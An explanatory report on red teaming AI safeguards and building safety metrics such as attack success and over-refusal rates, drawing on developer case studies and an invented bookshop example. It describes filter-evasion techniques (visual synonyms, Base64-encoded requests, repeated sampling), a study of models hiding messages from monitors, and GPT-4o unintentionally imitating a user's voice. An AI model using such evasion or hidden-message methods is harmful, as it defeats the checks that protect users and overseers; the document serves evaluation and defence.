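# Red teaming of AI safety mitigations and its use in building safety metrics

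## What red teaming tests and what a safety metric measures

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Red teamers may work for the system's developer or come from outside, and some use other AI models to write attacks. Much red teaming targets mitigations, also called safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop harmful behaviour, such as helping a user to build a weapon. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company has used outside red teamers for its leading models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

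Red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of which attacks worked and where filters failed. Developers now also run a set of attacks, calculate the share that succeed and compare it with the share for the previous model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and argue that the numbers often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. Whether the numbers support a conclusion depends on what the attacks were run against and how the results were converted into a number.

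### The layers around a deployed model

A model is the trained program itself. Ahmad and colleagues use "system" to mean one or more models together with the software, data inputs and interfaces around them. A chatbot is a system, and it has protections in several places.

The innermost mitigation is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers strengthen it with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that this method needs specific examples of failure, which is one reason developers want red teamers. They also report that attackers keep finding new ways to get past the model's defenses.

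Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that screen text. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might arrange them. An input classifier runs on every request, blocks harmful ones and logs each incident. An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together, and can block the answer before the user sees it.

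Monitoring works over a longer period, across many conversations and often after the fact, and it informs account enforcement. Clymer and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system for GPT-6 Astra. It also gives accounts that the company assesses as higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of requests, so two people can send the same request to the same model and get different answers.

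These layers also need upkeep. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates safeguards on the system and on access to it from "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two effective over time. Maintenance safeguards include cash rewards for reported attacks and rapid patching.

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth, and their strength depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose 10% of attacks get a harmful answer from a model, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers. Only 1% of attacks will get through both layers if the attacks that beat the model are no more likely than others to beat the classifier. But an attacker who disguises both the request and the answer may beat both, and the share of attacks that get through would then be much higher than 1%.

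### The bare model and the whole system

Attacking a model with its classifiers and monitoring switched off tests how well its refusal training holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports tests of this kind using jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, from a user that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI cautions that the results cover "one layer of robustness in our safety stack" and that its production classifiers make a successful jailbreak much harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as an improvement to the model layer. Readers cannot use those figures to work out what share of attacks would succeed against the finished product.

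Testing the bare model is still useful because a strong classifier can hide the fact that the model's own refusals have got worse. The weakness then surfaces only when the classifier misses something or when a customer gets access with looser filters. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn about underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what general users will encounter, and it states which one each test used. With a single safety score for "the model", readers couldn't tell which product was meant.

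Testing the whole system better reflects what a real attacker faces, but it makes failures and successes harder to trace to individual components. If the input classifier blocks an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused it.

If a developer keeps banning its red teamers' accounts, they spend less time looking for vulnerabilities and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose running two experiments instead. In the main evaluation, the developer bans nobody, but tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that time sets the size of the penalty. The resulting estimate of effort holds only if both teams are at least as able as the people they stand in for.

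GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and don't address others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate report for each major way in which a company offers a model.

### Discovering risks and stress-testing mitigations

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks, as when testers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice. The second is to stress-test mitigations by looking for inputs that evade them. The third is to bring in expertise that the developer may lack, for instance in medicine or regional politics, and the fourth is to get an assessment with fewer real or perceived conflicts of interest.

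Discovery and stress-testing produce different kinds of evidence. A tester looking for new risks starts without an agreed definition of failure, so the result is a description, and a percentage would mean little. A stress test starts with a rule that the mitigation should enforce, so the tester can count the attempts that break it. Most safety metrics come from stress tests, so they track problems that somebody has already recognised.

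OpenAI's use of the term "red teaming" has narrowed in this direction. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests specific safeguards and supplies data for evaluations, from "expert probing", in which specialists try out their own scenarios and judge how much help the model gives. The document also describes limits on outside assessors' independence. OpenAI pays them regardless of what they find, but they sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before release.

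What testers can learn also depends on which version of the model they get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no mitigations | Early capabilities and the base level of risk | The safety of the product; also some capabilities, since a model without later training is harder to use |
| Before release, partial mitigations | How well model-level protections such as refusals work, and what later training has added to capabilities | The safety of the product |
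| Before release, model and system mitigations | How well some system-level protections work | Possibly policy enforcement, and detection and response |
| After release | How the full product behaves, with enforcement and connected tools | Any chance to act before users have access |

Unfortunately, the only version certain to include every protection is the one in the table's last row, which users already have. Testing the version at the other end of the table, without mitigations, can establish how dangerous a capability is, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) makes clear that such a test would not necessarily find gaps in the protections the developer plans to add.

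### The parts of a safety metric

The most common metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge considers achieved under a stated procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues break the procedure into a set of base prompts, a system in a particular configuration, a judge, and a rule for combining the individual verdicts into one number. Each base prompt plainly states something harmful that an attacker wants. The configuration includes the system's standing instructions and the settings that control how it generates text. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model.

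With one attempt per goal, the calculation in their notation comes to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P'_i;\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is a base prompt, $P'_i$ is the attacker's altered version of it, $L$ is the system, and $\phi$ is the system's configuration. $J$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The judge compares the response to $P'_i$ with the original goal $P_i$, because the attack succeeds only if the response gives the attacker what the base prompt was meant to obtain.

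Every term can change the result. Harder base prompts, a different mix of harms, or a different configuration will change it. For example, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai product improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests without any change to the model. Allowing several attempts per goal can raise the rate, and a judge's errors can raise or lower it.

The judge can grade answers on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. Clymer and colleagues have the developer score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. A yes-or-no judge handles an attack badly when it gets past the refusal but produces a vague or useless reply, and a scale can give that reply a low score. Using the scale also gives the developer another reason to keep an unprotected version of the model, for comparison.

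Some developers instead report the share of attacks that the system withstood, which gives the same information but makes a higher number better.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside it

Over-refusal occurs when a system refuses or blocks a legitimate request. Testers measure its rate by sending the system harmless prompts, usually ones that touch on sensitive subjects, and calculating the share that it refuses or blocks.

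Suppose a developer tests its system with 200 attack prompts and 1,000 legitimate ones. In the current version, 40 attacks succeed and the system refuses 20 legitimate requests, so the attack success rate is 20% and the over-refusal rate is 2%. After an update, 10 attacks succeed and the system refuses 180 legitimate requests, which changes the rates to 5% and 18%. Judged by attack success alone, the update is a fourfold improvement. A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless.

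Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to a product is harmful and that the test rates carry over to ordinary traffic. (They usually would not, because developers pick hard cases for both test sets.) In 100,000 requests, the update would stop 15 more harmful ones and block 15,984 more legitimate ones. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon, but it plainly is not if they are for mild insults. The two rates cannot determine whether the update is worthwhile, but without the rate for legitimate requests, nobody would know that the update blocks more of them.

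Real models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reported in 2026 that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Better training can improve both rates at once, and OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both compared with its predecessors.

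Both rates have to be measured on the same configuration. Mythos 5.1's low over-refusal rate covers only the model's own replies. Fable 5.1 users' requests also go through classifiers, which Anthropic has deliberately set to block some harmless cybersecurity work while it improves their accuracy.

### From a finding to a metric

A metric of this kind usually begins when a single tester gets a surprising reply from a model and documents the failure. The developer then decides whether it breaks a policy, repairs the weakness, builds a test from the example and reruns that test on later models. Some of what the tester found is lost at nearly every step.

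Red teaming findings are incomplete from the start, because testers can report only what they thought to try on the version they had. Documentation then leaves out more. Ahmad and colleagues list the usual elements of a record: the prompt and response or the whole conversation, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Unless the tester adds them, the record omits earlier failed attempts and the time they took, so a lucky first try can look the same as a week's work. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the formats will have to change as testers move to long conversations and to models that operate other software.

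In OpenAI's description, the developer next asks whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, the company may write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. This step can turn a discovery into something countable, but a tester's concern can also disappear here because the developer decides what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and developers may disagree about acceptable behaviour.

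The repair may be new training, a better classifier or a change to account rules, and it changes what the example can show. Once developers have trained a model on an attack, the model's success against that attack shows that the repair worked, but little about its resistance to other attacks. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem in its fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra by taking half the prompts from a held-out attacker, whose outputs it had not used in training.

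To build the test, developers check the quality of the examples and often have a model write many more prompts based on them. A rule or classifier then judges the replies in place of the human tester. This step makes the test cheap to repeat but loses the most information, because fixed prompts cannot adapt to each answer as the tester did. The test misses some policies altogether because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, developers may enforce them through monitoring and action against accounts, which no single reply can reveal. Outsiders often cannot check what the test does cover, since publishing a working attack could help people misuse the model.

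The last step is to repeat known attacks to check that a repaired weakness has stayed repaired, which is called a regression test. OpenAI did this for Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Comparisons with older models need more care. Attacker models wrote the prompts in Astra's fixed set to defeat past GPT models, so the older models' lower scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts, as the company explains. Policies, judges and datasets also change between releases, so OpenAI prints figures for the latest versions of its earlier models beside Astra's and warns that scores from previous system cards are generally not comparable with these figures.

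## How developers have turned red-team findings into repeatable tests

Developers' accounts of how they build tests from red-team findings each describe a problem, usually a fix, and sometimes a score. The earliest, from 2022, include no figures. By 2025, OpenAI was publishing both a safety rate and an over-refusal rate for a test set it had built from red teamers' work.

### Early findings without scores

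DALL-E 2 had filters to stop people from making sexually explicit images. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside red teamers evaded the filters with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. A filter that checks only the wording will let this request through, although the picture may look like blood.

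OpenAI strengthened its defences before release, and its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported further improvements to the text filters. Ahmad and colleagues don't give the share of attempts that worked before or after the fix. Visual synonyms also worked on early versions of DALL-E 3, which OpenAI took as evidence that filtering requests was not enough by itself. For DALL-E 3, it combined request filters with a filter on finished images, lists of blocked words, refusals by ChatGPT and changes to the training data.

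Red teamers found that GPT-4 could read and write encoded text such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters. An encoded request might get past a filter that looks for plain words. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it. This test was broader than the original finding, because anyone can reverse Base64, whereas a private code between two models could hide messages from the people monitoring them. A high score would show that the models have this ability, but not that any safeguard had failed. Ahmad and colleagues do not describe a fix or report a score.

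In this case, the red teamers contributed a topic for a test, and OpenAI's staff designed the test. OpenAI likewise says in its safety document for GPT-4 that work with specialists helped it choose which automatic evaluations to build.

### Growing a test set from seeds

Red teamers can also supply the prompts. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat, a search chatbot and its first product to use GPT-4. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two rounds of testing. In the first, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in fields such as law, security and policy explored GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's mitigations. In the second, more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat with the mitigations in place. They worked in weekly sprints on chosen features and risks, and passed their results to the teams responsible for measuring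 and fixing problems.

Microsoft used the examples as seeds, or starting prompts from which a developer builds a larger test set. Microsoft says that its experts spent hundreds of hours on Bing Chat before release. The second round of red teaming started from a list of risks identified in the first but also found new ones, which a test set built after the first round would have missed. Microsoft's case study doesn't give the size of the datasets or any results from them.

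According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company and outside experts began red teaming for biological weapons risks by working out which information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a danger. Causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information, so counting single alarming answers could overstate the risk.

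Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing Anthropic's model. They learned to jailbreak it and used a version without the monitoring and account enforcement that covered the public product. As part of the project, Anthropic built automated tests of the model's capabilities. It also found that changes to training reduced harmful answers and that classifiers made it harder to extract a chain of expert-level information. Anthropic added these protections to its public model but withheld the detailed findings as too sensitive. It published no scores, so outsiders cannot verify the size of the improvement.

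Anthropic also said that it wanted to repeat one experiment on future models, measuring how much faster someone could work towards causing harm with a model than with a search engine. In later studies of weapons-related tasks, Anthropic found that novices with access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than participants without a model. But even the best plan from someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A test that graded factual answers separately could easily have missed those mistakes.

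Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a general version of the method. Experts write a precise description of a threat and try various ways to get the model to produce it. As they learn which inputs work, they standardise their approach. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on those inputs. Anthropic has used this method for national security risks and for election integrity. The company says the variations cover a wider range than the originals, but it doesn't report how much they differ from the originals or from each other.

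Some developers have automated most of the human work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a Google DeepMind project in which one language model wrote about 500,000 questions for another, called Gopher, and an automated classifier identified the offensive replies.

### When red-team data and user data disagree

Red teamers testing DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the red teamers' own. When people use DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, ChatGPT rewrites their prompts before passing them to the image model, so a GPT-4 classifier graded whether ChatGPT had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

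Grading the rewritten text takes little compute because it doesn't require generating an image. But it tests only one layer of the system, and a judge that reads only text may miss a visual synonym for the same reason an input filter does. OpenAI's published scores came from other tests, which it ran on the finished images.

Red teamers found that they could get pictures of public figures by hinting at the person's identity without giving a name. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names, changes to how ChatGPT rewrote prompts, and a classifier for finished images. It then tested the system on 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

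OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from early users, chosen because they were likely to produce images of public figures. About 0.7% still did. That is only a handful of images, but GPT-4's prompts, which were more explicit, produced none. The system refused about 63% of the users' prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the refused prompts were legitimate.

The gap was much wider for the classifier that looked for sexual content in finished images. OpenAI compared successive versions by their area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen forbidden image a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 and a perfect classifier 100. Between the first version and the last, the AUC rose from 98.4 to 98.8 on a red-team test set and from 63.7 to 85.1 on data from early users.

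The first version's performance on the users' data was closer to guessing, although the red-team result alone would have made it look nearly perfect. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the red-team images may have been more blatant.

OpenAI had labelled the training images for the first version of the classifier according to the prompts behind them, but a prompt that looked unsafe could produce a harmless picture, so it corrected many of the labels. The classifier also tended to miss pictures in which only a small area was offensive, so OpenAI made training examples by pasting pieces of sexual images into harmless ones. On a set of 64 difficult images, many of them of this kind, the first version caught one and the last caught 41. The last version caught 50 when it checked three parts of each image instead of only the centre.

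OpenAI reports that the rate at which innocent but suggestive-sounding prompts led to sexualised images "dropped to 0.7%". It doesn't give the earlier rate, which makes this figure harder to interpret.

### A detector for imitated voices

More than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o from March to June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The model can hold a spoken conversation in one of several preset voices. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the user's voice instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. The imitation was unintentional, but the ability to copy voices could help people commit fraud.

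OpenAI trained the model on examples in the approved voices and built a separate classifier to check the audio as the model produced it. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output. OpenAI tested the classifier on samples of other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

The detector caught every real deviation in the test, both in English and in other languages (recall of 1.0). About one in 25 of its alarms was false in English, and about one in 20 in other languages (precision of 0.96 and 0.95).

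These figures measure the detector's performance, not how often the model imitates people. OpenAI acknowledges that unintended imitation remains a weakness but doesn't report how often it happens. Precision also depends on how common deviations were in the test, which OpenAI doesn't report either. If half of the English clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. If it did the same in real conversations, and the model strayed in one conversation in 1,000, then 100,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and about 4,200 false ones. OpenAI says that the detector cuts off more non-English conversations than necessary, which is hard to infer from the difference between 0.95 and 0.96.

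This case is unusually good evidence that human testers can find what existing tests would miss. OpenAI made many of GPT-4o's audio tests by converting written prompts into speech, and it normally scored only the text of the reply. That text would be the same whichever voice the model used, so those tests could not have detected the imitation.

Other results for GPT-4o include a baseline and a measure of over-refusal. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name the speaker of a famous quotation. Training raised correct refusals from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to permitted requests from 70% to 83%.

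OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of two configurations of GPT-4o's built-in image generator on a dataset from external red teaming. With only the filters on prompts and images, 95.5% of the results were safe and the system complied with 94.1% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, the figures became 97.1% and 85.6%. The extra layer cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

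### An invented finding, step by step

Developers rarely publish every step between a finding and a test, so a made-up case is easier to follow. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the endings of mystery novels. A red teamer asks it to review a novel in the detective's voice, and the review names the murderer.

The tester saves the whole conversation, the chatbot's version and the settings. They rate the harm as low and note that the trick worked on the third of five attempts.

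**Policy decision.** The shop's rule forbids the chatbot from revealing an ending "when a customer asks for it", but this customer asked only for a review. The shop decides to count the reply as a failure and changes the rule so that the chatbot may identify the murderer only to customers who say they have finished the book.

The tester writes 12 seed prompts that each use a different approach, such as asking for a poem or for a letter from one character to another. Prompts that differed only in the book's title would test the same weakness 12 times.

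A language model writes 50 variants of each seed, or 600 in all. Staff delete any that have changed so much that an honest answer would no longer break the rule.

Software compares the remaining prompts and removes near-duplicates. The shop keeps 20 prompts per seed, 240 in total. If it had kept the duplicates, one easily repeated trick could have dominated the score.

To grade the replies, the shop has a model judge whether a reader could identify the murderer from each one. A rule that searched for the murderer's name would miss a reply that says "the victim's brother did it", and it would wrongly fail one that lists the murderer among six suspects. Two employees grade a sample of replies by hand to check the model's verdicts.

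The shop writes 240 benign requests that resemble the attacks but should get an answer. Some ask for a review that doesn't reveal the ending, and others come from customers who have finished the book and want to discuss the murderer.

**Baseline run.** The shop tests the chatbot before repairing it, since otherwise it would have nothing to compare later scores with. It then trains the chatbot on variants of nine seeds and keeps the other three seeds, with all their variants, out of training. The results might look like this:

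| Test prompts | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the nine seeds used in training (180) | 63 succeed (35%) | 3 succeed (1.7%) |
| Attacks from the three seeds kept out of training (60) | 21 succeed (35%) | 15 succeed (25%) |
| Benign requests (240) | 12 refused (5%) | 36 refused (15%) |

The attack success rate falls from 35% to 7.5% across all 240 attacks, but only to 25% for the attacks that the shop kept out of training. Most of the improvement is therefore confined to approaches used in training. The shop would have missed this if it had pooled all the variants and kept a random quarter out of training, because nearly every attack in that quarter would have closely resembled one in the training data. The chatbot also refuses three times as many legitimate requests as before.

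### What case reports cannot establish

Developers decide which of their cases to publish. Ahmad and colleagues use the DALL-E and GPT-4o findings to illustrate the value of external red teaming, so they had reason to leave out findings that produced nothing useful. They don't say how many findings OpenAI received, how many it turned into tests, or how many of those tests later caught a problem. The published cases show that a finding can become a useful test, but not how often that happens.

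The cases also lack a comparison group. OpenAI's early users, for example, also ran into the problem with public figures, so the company might have found and fixed it without red teamers. Because OpenAI changed several protections between the early and launch versions of DALL-E 3, nobody can tell from the scores which change helped. A developer could learn more by building two test sets of equal size, one from red-team findings and the other from its written policies, and checking which better predicted failures after release, but none of these accounts reports such a comparison.

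Generated variants create a statistical problem too. A set of 240 prompts sounds large, but if variants of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together, it holds much less information than 240 unrelated prompts would. Survey researchers, who face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, estimate the effective number of independent observations as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

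where $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ is the number of variants per seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of variants from the same seed. If $\rho$ is 0 the variants behave independently, and if it is 1 they all give the same result.

The bookshop's test has 240 prompts, made up of 20 variants of each of 12 seeds. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the test is about as precise as one with 23 independent prompts. The margin of error on its baseline of 35% is then about plus or minus 20 percentage points, compared with 6 points if all 240 prompts were independent. Writing ten times as many variants of the same 12 seeds would raise the effective number of independent prompts only from 23 to 24, whereas adding 12 new seeds with 20 variants each would double that number.

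## What an attack success rate measures and when two can be compared

Adding new seeds makes an attack success rate more precise, but a precise rate can still be the wrong one to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues use a made-up example to separate what a team observes from what it would like to conclude. The team tries two jailbreak methods on the same system, and the established method achieves 40% of its goals while the new one achieves 65%. The new method did better in the experiment. Saying it would also do better on other harmful requests is an inference from a sample, and calling it the superior method adds a judgment that this kind of success is what matters.

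Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients survived for two years on a new treatment and 40% survived for three years on the old one, nobody could conclude that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. They argue that red teaming studies often contain mismatches like this. The mismatches are easy to miss because researchers call all the numbers attack success rates.

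### The quantity behind the rate

Statisticians call the true value that a study tries to estimate its estimand. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as α. The value of α depends on the threat model, which in computer security is a description of an attacker's aims, access and resources. They give it a statistical form with three parts:

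$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion $s$ determines which responses count as undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ sets how often each harmful request appears. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ specify the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints. If the attacker can try more than once, the definition also needs a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds.

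A real test only approximates this definition. If undesirable behaviour means a breach of the developer's policy, then $s$ is the verdict an expert on that policy would reach, and the judge is a cheaper substitute for the expert. The base prompts are also a sample that may not resemble $\mathcal{D}$.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. "Conceptual coherence" requires that the difference between the two estimands would support the claim. "Measurement validity" requires that each rate accurately estimate its own estimand. A test can meet only one of them. For example, if a developer defined undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a simple program could judge every response perfectly, but the rate would provide no information about safety.

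A comparison can be unfair even when both systems are tested with the same procedure, for instance if the developer has trained the newer system on the test prompts. A fair comparison may also need different procedures. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French prompts, although one definition of toxic speech can cover both.

The goal distribution makes it hard to compare attack success rates across categories of harm. A system might fail on 30% of prompts about hate speech and 10% of prompts about crime because it handles hate speech worse, or because whoever wrote the crime prompts made them easier to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice's exam in one subject and a graduate's exam in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts were samples of what users ask, but few test sets are sampled this way, and sets built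 from an older model's failures are not.

### One attempt or several hundred

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This formula explains much of a gap that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023. Their jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had many more chances to succeed. The established method refined each attack over 500 steps, but only one reply to the final version counted. The new method collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

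Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings for generating text made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to prompts that had almost none, and 49 attempts were enough to turn that chance into a success.

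Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat repeated attempts with the unaltered prompt. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per goal, against a baseline of one attempt with the unaltered prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, at a highly random sampling setting, it succeeded on 83% of goals against Llama 2 7B Chat. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but any new jailbreak should have to beat the 50-attempt baseline.

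Two systems with equal rates for single attempts can also differ greatly under repeated attack. The following invented systems all have an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt:

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | Half the prompts succeed 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
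| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 50% | 1% |

To predict the rate after $k$ attempts, a tester needs the distribution of the per-prompt success probability $p$, because the rate is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the prompts. For a given first-attempt average, the rate after many attempts is highest when all prompts share the same $p$. Which system is safest depends on the threat. A persistent attacker with one particular goal will probably succeed against the system in the first column but will almost always fail against the one in the last. If a single success on any prompt would be a disaster, the system in the last column is no safer, since attacks on its weak prompts succeed every time.

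Rankings of attacks can change in the same way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1 mini with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. One attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They propose a way to predict such changes. A tester makes $n$ attempts on every prompt, fits a curve to the spread of success probabilities, and extrapolates to a larger number $N$:

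$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many prompts have almost no chance of success. Suppose that attacks have succeeded on 60% of prompts after 100 attempts each. If $a$ is 0.4, they will have succeeded on about 84% after 1,000 attempts, but if $a$ is 0.1, only about 68%. Using 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, system, judge and prompts. It also assumes that every attempt on a given prompt has the same chance of success, whereas a human attacker learns from failure.

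Developers don't always report enough for readers to tell which rate they are seeing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive one response at a time, so the per-response rate would be closer to what they experience.

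### Harmful prompts that break no policy

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and in some categories the rate was above 80%. The models may have been very unsafe, or many of the prompts may have been harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many harmless ones. In the adult content category, one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

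Many of the ten prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as produce campaign posts, without giving the details it would need. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 responded to some of these by asking for more information, and it refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation. Chu and colleagues had nonetheless reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5, and presented them as evidence that attacks could defeat OpenAI's explicit ban.

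Harmless prompts in a test set can badly distort a comparison. Suppose that 30 of 100 supposedly harmful prompts are acceptable to answer. A system that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 makes no mistakes, but its attack success rate of 30% looks worse than the 0% of a system that refuses everything.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If the true success probability is α, the judge will on average report

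$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The first term covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes:

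| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge causes the entire gap of 14 percentage points, and testing more prompts would only make the gap look more certain. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem.

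As with the GPT-4o voice detector, most of a judge's positives can be false when real cases are rare. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured success rate will be nearly 6%.

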